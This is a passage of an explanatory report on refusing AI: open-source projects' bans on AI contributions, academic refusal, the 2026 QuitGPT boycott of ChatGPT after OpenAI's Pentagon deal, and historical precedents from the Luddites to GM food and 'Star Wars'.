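Zig's main concern is its contributors. Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, explains that a maintainer could often write a change in less time than it takes to help a newcomer get it right. Maintainers help anyway, because some newcomers go on to do years of valuable work. Cro compares this to poker, where good players are said to play the person rather than the cards.

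Suppose, to use invented numbers, that helping a newcomer takes five hours and one newcomer in 20 becomes a regular who later contributes 200 hours of work. The project then gets back an average of ten hours per newcomer, twice the time it spent helping. If an equal number of people arrive who only pass on a chatbot's answers and never become regulars, the average falls to five hours, and the project no longer gains time by helping newcomers.

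Cro reports that most AI-based contributions to Zig were bad. Some didn't compile, and some first-time contributors sent changes 10,000 lines long. He gives no counts, so the claim rests on his experience as a maintainer. He accepts that a person could use AI and still be a good contributor, but thinks Zig loses little by turning such people away, because it has more willing contributors than it can handle. A small project with few new contributors may lose more under the same rule.

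The ban also protects learning. The project needs people who know Zig's code, and newcomers get to know it by working through problems themselves. They may learn nothing if a model solves the problems for them.

AI has shifted work from the person who writes code to the person who reviews it. Bonzini points out that AI makes a patch easier to produce but no easier to understand, and perhaps harder, since a reviewer can't assume that the sender thought about every line. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* found that the best single predictor of how productive people felt with AI was how many lines of its code they accepted at once. This explained only about a tenth of the variation in how productive they felt, and some of them may have revised the code heavily afterwards. Still, a programmer can feel productive while leaving most of the checking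 to somebody else.

Projects have also tried to reduce the number of submissions without banning AI. In 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people who report security flaws, and the code-hosting site GitHub began letting projects accept changes only from chosen collaborators. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that such limits deal with the volume of submissions but not with trust. His examples include the attack on the compression tool xz, discovered in 2024. Somebody using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in xz after contributing to it for more than two years and becoming a maintainer, a record that would have made them look like an excellent bet in Cro's terms.

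Code hosts also have to pay for storage. Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts Zig and other projects, stopped accepting projects that consist mostly of AI-written code after its members voted for a ban in July 2026. Human-written projects can still accept an occasional AI-written patch. *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that a storage drive that once cost Codeberg about €700 now costs €3,700.

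### When a community disagrees about ethics

Gentoo gives both ethical and practical reasons for its ban. Its council objected to copyright violations in training, AI's use of energy and water, harm to employees, and the help that AI gives to spammers and fraudsters. The ban mainly keeps Gentoo's own developers from taking part in these harms. It does not directly reduce most of them, and someone who installs Gentoo may still run plenty of software that AI helped to write.

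Unlike an individual, a project that refuses AI needs a rule for everyone. Codeberg's ban passed by 358 votes to 144, so more than a quarter of those who took a side opposed it. Contributors to the programming language Rust have also been divided over AI. In February 2026 Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's leading developers, collected their views. Some found the tools useful in their daily work, and others opposed them on moral grounds.

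The argument continued over a proposed policy, including whether it should address ethics at all. Cecile, whose essay grew out of this debate, writes that critics accused her and others like her of setting moral questions aside, much as some people want to keep politics out of open source, which she denies. The critics do have a point about neutrality, though. If a policy considers only the quality of code and allows AI-written code, a maintainer who thinks AI is wrong will have to review it or leave the work to others, even though the policy may seem fair to both sides.

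Disclosure is a partial solution. If contributors say when they have used AI, a maintainer who objects can leave those patches to a colleague. Some projects may lose this option, because AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a ready-made rule that any project can adopt, forbids notes about AI tools. The rule requires contributors to write their own messages and understand their code, but does not regulate what they do on their own computers.

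### Can anyone enforce a ban?

AI now writes a large share of new code, and no test can reliably show whether a person or a model wrote a particular patch, so some people object that Zig's ban on AI can't be enforced. Cro thinks they have misunderstood the ban. Some contributors who denied using AI revealed that they had used it as soon as maintainers asked questions, because their replies repeated a model's mistakes.

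This method catches careless users better than careful ones. A programmer who has a model write a patch, then studies every line until she can defend it, will probably get past Zig's maintainers. If a project only wants to save reviewers' time, this does little harm, because a patch like hers is easy to review. But a project worried about copyright has a serious problem, since she can understand every line without knowing that the model copied it. Better models will make fewer obvious mistakes, so more of their code will get through.

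People who haven't used AI can also be suspected of using it, as has happened in artists' communities. QEMU declines a contribution if its maintainers know or suspect that AI was involved. *Human Responsible* lets a maintainer close a submission without explaining why, and apologises in advance to anyone wrongly accused.

Banning AI from finding bugs probably does more harm than banning it from writing code. In autumn 2025, curl's developers fixed about 50 bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools, months before they ended the payments that had attracted so many worthless AI reports. A project that rejects accurate reports leaves flaws unfixed, and attackers can use AI to find them.

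A ban can also keep useful code out of a project. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its developers use their own version of Zig, which they changed to build Bun four times faster. According to Willison, they said that because of the ban, they didn't plan to offer the improvement to Zig. A Zig developer gave other reasons for not wanting it, so Zig might have rejected it even without the ban.

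### Refusal in universities

Academics who refuse AI often give more openly moral reasons than software projects do. In July 2025 Melanie Dusseau and Miriam Reynoldson published an open letter from educators who refuse to adopt generative AI, and it gathered more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories' pledges included not using it to mark students' work or design their courses. This is closer to abstention than a software project's ban is, because it covers the signatories' own conduct as well as what they accept from others.

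In an open letter in June 2025, a group of academics based mainly in the Netherlands called on their universities to keep AI out of their software systems, ban it from student assignments and protect the freedom of staff to reject it. Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and colleagues set out the reasoning that September in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. They argue that scientists helped society accept tobacco and combustion engines too readily, and that universities should resist the technology industry's marketing this time. They also complain that routine updates added chatbots to office software without anyone asking staff or students.

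Several of the paper's authors study computing or use computer models in their research, and the title objects to *uncritical* adoption. A psychologist who builds a small neural network to test a theory of memory could agree with them, though that would be harder if she also let ChatGPT summarise the articles she cites.

Teachers of writing have developed their own version of refusal. *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*, a 2024 guide by Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes, presents refusal as a range of deliberate choices that depend on what people are free to do. A professor with a permanent post can exclude AI from her course, while a part-time lecturer whose department has told him to teach it may only be able to drop one exercise.

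The main objection to all this is that students will encounter AI at work and need to learn to use it well. That is a good argument for teaching them about AI and, in some courses, for letting them practise with it. It is a weaker argument for allowing AI in a first-year writing class, where the purpose of an essay is to make students work out what they think.

Open letters attract people who already agree with them, so they can't show how common refusal is among academics. The survey of scientists gives a better idea, though it isn't a random sample either. In July and August 2025, it covered 868 scientists who program, nearly all at American universities. About a quarter didn't regularly use AI for programming, and 210 people explained why in their own words.

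Ethical reasons, most often the environment and the conduct of AI companies, came up in 45 of the 210 answers. Other reasons were wanting to keep learning to program unaided (45 answers), having no need for AI (42), finding that it didn't save time (41), and finding it inaccurate (40). One person who cited the environment would still use AI "if I am desperate".

The 45 who gave ethical reasons make up about 5% of everyone surveyed. This understates moral opposition, because scientists who object to AI but use it anyway weren't asked the question. Models have become much better at programming since 2025, so fewer scientists would probably call them slow or inaccurate today. The ethical objections don't depend on how well the tools work, and a better tool may give a student less reason to learn to program.

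A French study suggests that confidence also plays a part. In *L'auto-efficacité numérique comme fondement d'un cadre d'usage des IA génératives*, Tali Otmani (2026) surveyed 265 university staff who teach and do research, and sorted them into the engaged, the thoughtfully reserved and the "critical resisters". How they used AI was linked to how capable they felt with digital tools. Otmani recommends support suited to each person's confidence, which may help a lecturer who is nervous about chatbots. It won't change the mind of a lecturer who has read about how companies train chatbots and decided against using them. Wyatt made a similar point about people who had considered the internet and turned it down.

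### What they want from government

The software projects and academics ask little of government. QEMU expects to revise its policy as the law becomes clearer. A court ruling or new statute on AI and copyright could therefore end its ban, but the policy doesn't call for either. Gentoo's ethical complaints overlap with those of people who campaign against AI's immediate harms, but its council decided only what contributions Gentoo would accept.

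The Dutch letter asks universities to act, and the educators' letter is mainly a pledge about the signatories' own teaching. Safety campaigners could find supporters among the people who signed, but neither letter calls for compulsory testing of powerful models, a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

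## What did the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT achieve?

The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT, which its organisers called QuitGPT, cost OpenAI very little money. It added to a wider backlash that pushed the company to tighten a contract with the Pentagon within days. Criticism from OpenAI's own staff probably influenced that decision more than cancelled subscriptions did.

### From a donation to a boycott

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Donald Trump. Brockman said he gave the money to support the AI industry as a whole, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower charity Psst.org, QuitGPT's organisers say they expected the donation to cause a scandal. When it didn't, they complained to friends, who offered to switch chatbots. Their first Instagram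 post got 20 million views. They also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened CVs with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

In February 2026 Futurism reported that the QuitGPT campaign claimed 700,000 supporters. The marketing expert Scott Galloway ran his own campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, which asked people to leave a long list of technology companies. His website recommended QuitGPT to anyone who wanted to do just one thing. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman also urged people to cancel their subscriptions, which he said takes ten seconds, in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*.

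The Pentagon then demanded unrestricted use of Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar military contractors from doing business with it, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that decide to strike without human oversight, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI made its own deal hours later. Many people saw this as a betrayal because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's limits.

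QuitGPT's count reached 1.5 million within days and 2.5 million about a week after the deal. On 3 March about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

### Organisers' claims and outside measurements

| | Organisers' claim | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4.5 million | None |
| Rise in ChatGPT uninstalls | Almost 600% after the Pentagon deal | 295% in one day, US only |
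| Cancelled subscriptions | More than 200,000 | None |
| Fall in OpenAI's market value | $1.5 billion | None |

The 4.5 million supporters did not all leave ChatGPT. Farrant explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* that the earlier count of 1.5 million included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. In June the website's total was four million, compiled from signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Unless the organisers remove duplicates, a student who signed the petition and shared two posts could be counted three times. Even if all 4.5 million had left, they would be only 0.5% of the 900 million weekly users reported in FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

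MediaPost wrote that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, more than seven times the organisers' estimate. It probably mistook the earlier count of all supporters for a count of cancellations.

The best outside evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls rose 295% on Saturday 28 February, to nearly four times Friday's number. Over the four days to 3 March, Sensor Tower's average for uninstalls was three times the previous month's level. The organisers claim a rise of almost 600%, which would mean nearly seven times as many uninstalls. They may have used a different period or starting point, but they don't give a source.

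These percentages can't be turned into a number of people, because Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls on a normal day. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using the website.

ChatGPT's audience hardly shrank. Its daily American users fell by 13% between Friday and Saturday, but some of that drop was probably due to the weekend, since many people use chatbots for work. Compared with the previous Monday, daily users were down by 2% and website visits by 17%, which the weekend may also partly explain. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday 2 March.

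### What it cost OpenAI

If 200,000 people each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI lost $48 million a year (200,000 × $20 × 12). The company's revenue was running at $25 billion a year at the end of February, so the loss was about 0.2% of revenue. This assumes that nobody resubscribed and that everyone would otherwise have paid for the full year.

OpenAI was also growing fast. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports annualised revenue of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, which means it rose by about $60 million a day in the first two months of 2026. The boycott therefore cost OpenAI less than one day's growth. Even if MediaPost were right about 1.5 million cancellations, the loss would be $360 million a year, or about six days' growth.

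The claimed $1.5 billion fall in market value is about 31 times the lost subscription revenue. OpenAI's shares weren't trading on a stock exchange, so there was no public share price in which to observe a fall. The organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by a ratio that investors were using to value the company. If so, the figure restates the estimate of 200,000 cancellations.

OpenAI could lose more money when an institution cancels than when an individual does. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter of the boycott collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers say is worth more than $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions.

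The effect on OpenAI's reputation was easier to see. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on 28 February, and more than 5,000 arrived on 2 March. Writing an angry review takes less effort than giving up a useful tool, and some reviewers may never have been regular users. But Altman plainly noticed the criticism. He wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

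### Changes to the contract

OpenAI's original agreement allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes", with restrictions on monitoring Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that these restrictions left out information that data brokers sell, such as phone locations and browsing histories. For example, the military could have bought location records and asked a model to work out who had attended a protest.

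On 2 March OpenAI announced new terms. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), they bar "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI and the department had not yet formally signed the new language.

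The protest can't have caused the change, because it took place a day later (FOX 10 Phoenix, *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*). The Decoder credits both employees who questioned the deal and customers who left. The employees probably had more influence, because a company can replace 200,000 subscribers in a day but needs much longer to replace its senior researchers. Many employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal "was worth it" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Altman first wrote his apology for staff and only later posted it publicly.

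Critics had also found a real flaw. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it became clear over the weekend that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance. OpenAI might have fixed the flaw without a boycott, but perhaps not within three days.

The improvement was limited. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance terms a significant improvement, but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. The contract still forbids the independent use of AI in weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's policies even if they later change. Another weakness is that the surveillance clause covers only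 "intentional" surveillance. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised further doubts about how far it would go to please the government.

The organisers say, correctly, that Altman admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly. KQ2 carried a CNN report that he called rushing it a "mistake". But he defended working with the military at the same meeting, and told employees that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026). The organisers also mention "some big employee resignations" since the launch, but they don't name anyone, and employees who left after the boycott began didn't necessarily leave because of it.

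### Leaving for a rival

QuitGPT was mostly a selective boycott. Its organisers say "we are not an anti-AI movement", and their website recommended Claude, Google's Gemini and several smaller chatbots as replacements.

Many supporters chose Claude. It became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. *Pathways to AGI* suggests that Anthropic's principles may suit its commercial interests better than critics had assumed. But the boycott doesn't explain the whole rise, because Claude had already climbed about 100 places from 124th between 28 January and 22 February, before the dispute came to a head. The dispute also put Claude in the news, so some people probably downloaded it out of curiosity. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

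Customers who switched to Claude rewarded Anthropic for its two limits, but switching didn't take their money out of military AI. Platformer reports that the American military used Claude to analyse data for strikes on Iran, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons because Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run them. Perrin Milliken, who works for a climate nonprofit, told Platformer that she had moved to Gemini because OpenAI was so quick to do what the government wanted, but Google also had a Pentagon contract.

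For safety campaigners, switching chatbots has mixed value because it gives companies a reason to compete over safeguards but still funds more capable models. That September, the AI critic Gary Marcus called on safety grounds for a boycott of all generative AI, which would include Claude. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading companies are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent.

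The protest on 3 March attracted the same sort of people as the boycott. Most of the protesters Platformer interviewed used AI regularly, many had recently left ChatGPT, and several had been using Claude all along. Rick Girling, a retired teacher who worried about billionaires and killer robots, was one of the few who abstained from AI. He pointed to a picture of a robot on a protest sign as an example of what he feared, and the reporter told him that AI had made the picture.

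David Krueger, a computer science professor who thinks AI could cause human extinction, told the reporter that he hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". The protesters had concerns ranging from job losses and data centres to Trump and extinction, and the reporter doubted that they shared much beyond their dislike of OpenAI. People who were happy with Claude also had little reason to join a coalition against AI in general.

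### When do boycotts work?

Most consumer boycotts fail. The psychologist Monroe Friedman examined 90 American boycotts in *Consumer Boycotts in the United States, 1970–1980* (1985) and judged about a quarter of them at least partly successful.

A boycott can succeed without reducing a company's sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, the sociologist Brayden King (2008) studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give way when the boycott got a lot of media attention and when their reputation was already declining. King found his cases in newspapers, so his results are weak evidence about boycotts that nobody reported. QuitGPT got plenty of attention, and the Pentagon deal gave journalists a reason to keep writing about it. OpenAI changed its contract while its revenue was still growing, which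 fits King's finding about media attention.

*Why We Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) found that people were less likely to join a boycott if they would miss the product. This fits Bregman's advice to keep a boycott narrow and easy, which QuitGPT did by naming one company and offering replacements. However, MediaPost argues that most consumers don't understand AI products well enough to know what to switch to. Its columnist found switching to Claude simple, but had already used it.

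Social media is a poor guide to how many people change what they buy. In 2020 the head of the American company Goya Foods praised Trump, and calls for a boycott spread widely online. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because supporters bought more, but the effect disappeared within three weeks. Uninstalls of ChatGPT did rise, so QuitGPT changed more behaviour than the Goya boycott did. But the Goya case is a good reason not to read much into 4.5 million signatures and shares, or a few days of app data.

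### From subscriptions to elections

The organisers said they would end the boycott only when OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The contract changes partly met the surveillance demand, but by December 2026 there was no sign that OpenAI had fully met either condition. The campaign was still criticising OpenAI in June, when the company was reported to have confidentially filed for a stock market listing, but the boycott has had little press coverage since.

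QuitGPT's organisers have also moved into electoral politics. Their *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to pledge to reject money from Leading the Future, a fund that opposes AI regulation and counts Brockman among its backers. More than 50 groups support the pledge, and its signatories include Senator Ed Markey. The sign-up form, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, appeals to a wider public than the boycott did. People can sign without giving up chatbots, and the form objects to bosses who insist on AI and to data centres that communities never agreed to. One signatory, the Virginia congressional candidate Tom Perriello, cited warnings from AI's own inventors about "existential and other risks".

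## What happened when earlier movements refused a technology?

Past movements that refused a technology seldom got rid of it. European campaigners against genetically modified food came closest, because they had allies in government and because supermarkets could drop the product cheaply. Other movements won exemptions or short-lived concessions, or supported political campaigns that took years to succeed.

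### The Luddites

"Luddite" is now an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, but the original Luddites were skilled textile workers, many of whom used machines every day. In Nottinghamshire they knitted stockings on frames, which most of them rented, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. In *Engines of Mischief*, Randall (2006) traces their anger to falling piece rates, a glut of frames let out by speculators, and hosiers' use of wide frames to make cheap stockings. Wide frames produced flat cloth, which less skilled workers could cut up and sew into stockings that soon ruined the trade's reputation. Knitters believed that a royal charter banned such goods and allowed knitters to destroy the frames used to make them.

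In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold began by removing the jack-wires from wide frames, which stopped the machines without wrecking them. Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for fair treatment. When that failed, they smashed at least 50 frames in one night in March. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings, and the attacks died down over the summer.

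The frame-breaking resumed in November, and hosiers began making concessions again. Some raised the rate for black silk stockings by sixpence a pair, and the workmen published a letter of thanks that listed the firms that had signed. Everyone understood that those firms' frames were now safe. But the hosiers who met could not bind the rest of the trade, and those who paid the agreed rate had to compete with others who ignored it. Each agreement collapsed for this reason, and the frame-breaking began again.

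The government offered rewards, sent troops and, in early 1812, made frame-breaking punishable by death. A poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* offers £200 for information about masked men who broke five frames in a knitter's house near Nottingham. The knitters then asked Parliament for a law to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected their bill in July 1812.

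Yorkshire's Luddites fit the popular image better. They were croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, a trade the new shearing frames would have ended. In April 1812 they attacked Rawfolds Mill but failed to get in, and some of them later murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, dates the movement's decline in Yorkshire from these two events. An attack on an AI executive could similarly set back the movement against AI.

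The Luddites were probably never numerous. Richard Jones, in research described by the University of Cambridge, estimates there were no more than a couple of thousand in an industry that employed a million, and sees them as privileged tradesmen defending local interests. The Victorian Web estimates that they broke about a thousand machines in the first year, worth between £6,000 and £10,000. In response the government sent 14,000 soldiers, and the courts hanged about two dozen people, according to Christopher Klein of History.com.

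Griffin thinks repression and the strength of the new factories ended machine-breaking in textiles. Binfield also credits some concessions on wages and machinery, cheaper food, and the end of wartime trade restrictions that had cut off foreign customers. The two accounts are compatible, but Binfield's implies that the Luddites stopped partly because life had become more bearable.

Some earlier machine-breakers had managed to delay the machines they opposed. Riots in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies, which spun several threads at once, out of general use there until the late 1780s. Lancashire workers gave up sooner because the cotton industry was growing fast enough to employ the people the machines displaced.

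The Nottinghamshire knitters resemble the American screenwriters of 2023 more than they resemble people who abstain from AI, because both groups wanted a say in how employers used machines. The screenwriters got it through a contract that bound all the major studios, but the knitters had no such contract.

### Sugar without slavery

The British boycott of slave-grown sugar began after April 1791, when the House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's bill to abolish the slave trade. That July William Fox, a London bookseller, published a pamphlet asking people to give up sugar and rum from the West Indies. Julie Holcomb's *Blood-Stained Sugar* reports an estimate of at least 250,000 copies printed within two years.

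Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by going without for 21 months, which comes to about 450 pounds of sugar. The calculation assumes that planters would buy one fewer slave for every 450 pounds they failed to sell, and it has the same weakness as Kagan's argument about chickens. If the price fell a little and customers elsewhere bought the sugar, the family would save nobody by going without.

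Thomas Clarkson, who travelled the country collecting evidence against the slave trade, thought that 300,000 people had joined the boycott. *Blood-Stained Sugar* puts the figure at nearly half a million. If these estimates are right, 3% to 5% of Britain's roughly ten million people took part, but Clarkson was a campaigner and nobody kept a register. According to the popular-history blog post *Slave sugar and the boycott of 1791*, grocers reported that demand fell by a third. Even if they did, the boycott may not explain the whole fall, because in August 1791 a slave revolt disrupted the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), the world's largest sugar producer, and pushed up prices.

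Sugar suited a boycott because people saw it on the table every day and could replace it with honey or East Indian sugar, or drink their tea without it. Women had no vote, but they usually ran the household, and writers increasingly addressed them directly. Refusing sugar let them take part in a dispute that had been confined to Parliament.

Clarkson valued the boycott partly because he expected abstainers to sign petitions too. In early 1792 about 400,000 people signed more than 500 petitions against the slave trade, and in April the Commons voted 230 to 85 to end it gradually. The boycott probably helped, but abolitionists had already run a large petition campaign in 1788 without one. The Lords then stalled, and war with revolutionary France made any popular movement look dangerous. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807, and did not pass the act to free the slaves in most British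 colonies until 1833.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of the campaign group PauseAI, takes hope from how quickly abolitionists changed public opinion. The article adds that a shift that takes two decades would be too slow for anyone who expects AI to match human abilities soon. The abolitionist boycotters also wanted to free other people, while AI safety campaigners are asking the public to protect itself. Self-interest might make the safety campaigners' case easier, but abolitionists could point to victims who already existed.

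### The right to refuse vaccination

In 1853 Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for babies in England and Wales, and from 1867 magistrates could fine parents repeatedly. Some parents refused because they thought the state had no right to interfere with their children's bodies. Others feared infection, with some reason, because vaccinators often took fluid from one child's arm and put it into another's, which could pass on syphilis. A fine of up to 20 shillings might cost a labourer a week's wages, and parents who didn't pay could lose their furniture or go to prison.

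They made the most progress in Leicester. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated there in March 1885, and the following year voters elected a new board of guardians, the local body responsible for enforcing Parliament's law. The board stopped prosecuting, although the law still applied. The town relied instead on isolating smallpox patients and quarantining people who had been near them.

After seven years of study, a royal commission concluded in 1896 that vaccination worked, but advised the government to stop punishing honest objectors repeatedly. The Vaccination Act of 1898 therefore included a conscience clause. Parents could avoid the penalty if they satisfied magistrates that they "conscientiously" believed vaccination would harm their child, and magistrates issued more than 200,000 certificates before the end of that year. Nadja Durbach's history of the movement, *Bodily Matters*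 (2005), describes how some magistrates obstructed working-class applicants by refusing to be satisfied. Parliament replaced the interview with a signed declaration in 1907, and compulsory vaccination ended in 1948.

The objectors had wanted to abolish compulsory vaccination, but the exemption left it in place for everyone else. It also removed the grievance that had united them, since parents with a certificate had less reason to march. The same act addressed their best medical argument by promoting vaccine from calves in place of the arm-to-arm method. They were wrong on the main medical question, so their success isn't evidence that persistent refusers tend to be right.

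A conscience clause for AI would help the marketer "Jackie Adams", who started using AI because she feared for her career. An employer might have to accept her refusal, as the studios accepted the screenwriters'. But while a vaccination exemption let a parent keep the vaccinator away from his own child, an AI exemption wouldn't protect a person who fears superintelligence, because the effects of superintelligence would reach everyone.

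### Genetically modified food

European shoppers could reject genetically modified (GM) food without giving up anything they wanted. Companies such as Monsanto had engineered crops to resist insects or survive weedkiller, which helped farmers but saved shoppers little money and didn't improve the taste. From 1996 two British supermarket chains did sell clearly labelled GM tomato purée for less than the ordinary kind, and it sold well until opinion changed.

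Charlie Harrison's *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* (2023), based on at least 70 hours of research and a survey of six historians, dates the shift in European opinion against GM food to 1996–1999. In that period, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Newspapers had become more hostile after three events: the mad cow disease crisis, the arrival of GM crops from abroad and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. None showed that GM food was harmful. The mad cow crisis, though unrelated to genetic modification, had led people to distrust official assurances about food.

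Several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops in 1997, before supermarkets began giving up GM ingredients. Friends of the Earth put pressure on the chains with leaflets and media campaigns. Iceland, a British frozen-food retailer, gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by spring 1999. Harrison concludes that the supermarkets strengthened a trend they hadn't started, by showing politicians that customers preferred conventional crops. This differs from the usual account, in which shoppers persuaded supermarkets, which then persuaded governments.

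In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, enough to block approvals across the European Union. Harrison dates this unofficial moratorium to 1999–2002, though approvals didn't resume until 2004. The effects lasted much longer. In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The protests against GM food in the late 1990s were fairly small, and Harrison found none that drew tens of thousands of people. The campaigners' political advantages were more important. Green parties shared power in several countries, and each national government could act without waiting for the others. Manufacturers then faced different rules in different countries and came to prefer a single strict set of European rules.

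Activists also destroyed crops, often at night and without publicity, to make experiments more expensive. One British wheat trial needed £180,000 of extra security. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, which Harrison attributes partly to the activists. The moratorium must have contributed too, since a company has little reason to test a crop it can't get approved.

Refusing GM food worked only where shoppers could tell which products were GM. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya. Shops don't have to label the meat, milk or eggs from these animals, so a customer who would never buy GM tomato purée may eat GM-fed chicken every week.

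### Scientists against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". Two years later physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. They argued that no shield could reliably protect the population and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. They also objected to being used to promote the programme. One of its officials had said that the names of well-known universities would help him sell it to Congress.

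By 1986, about 6,500 academics and graduate students had pledged to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative research funding, including more than half the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments. They were refusing to supply a technology, which was riskier for graduate students, who might lose the only project on offer, than for established physicists, who could usually find another grant.

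The pledge didn't leave the programme short of scientists. Weapons laboratories and defence contractors did most of the work, and universities sent in more applications than the programme could fund. But the pledge did make it hard for the administration to say that the country's physicists were behind the plan. David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, added a technical argument when he resigned from an advisory panel in 1985. He argued that nobody could ever trust the shield's software, because it couldn't be tested under real conditions before a war.

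The United States never built the missile shield Reagan had described. Congress repeatedly gave him less money than he asked for, and for 1987 it approved about two-thirds of his request. It also restricted tests that would have broken the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The refusers wanted the cuts and the restrictions, but so did arms-control groups and members of Congress who worried about the budget deficit. The Soviet Union's collapse removed the original reason for the shield, and in 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the programme with a more modest one.

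### The five cases compared

| Case | Visibility of the product | Substitutes | Buyers | Demand on lawmakers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites (Nottinghamshire) | Low: bad stockings could pass for good ones | Narrow frames, at higher labour cost | Many hosiers, who couldn't hold to an agreement | Regulation of the trade | Brief wage gains, then defeat |
| Slave-grown sugar | High | Honey, East Indian sugar or none | Hundreds of thousands of households | Abolition of the slave trade | Abolition after 16 years |
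| Vaccination | High | Isolation and quarantine | None: the state imposed it | An end to compulsion | Exemption in 1898 |
| GM food | High if labelled, none in animal feed | Conventional crops, at little extra cost | A few supermarket chains | Bans and labels | Moratorium, and few GM crops since |
| Missile defence | High to scientists | Other research grants | One, the US government | Less money and respect for the treaty | Smaller budgets, no full shield |

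Every movement, including the Luddites, made a demand on lawmakers, so a demand isn't enough to succeed. The small number of buyers helped the campaign against GM food, but having a single buyer didn't help the physicists much, because that buyer had plenty of other people to hire.

The table doesn't show whether refusers could win over an authority with the power to act alone, which may matter more than any of its columns. Leicester's voters could elect guardians who stopped prosecuting, and opponents of GM food could persuade one national government at a time. The knitters, most of whom couldn't vote, had to persuade Parliament. Five cases are too few to prove this, and a different five might suggest something else.

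### Looking for precedents for a pause

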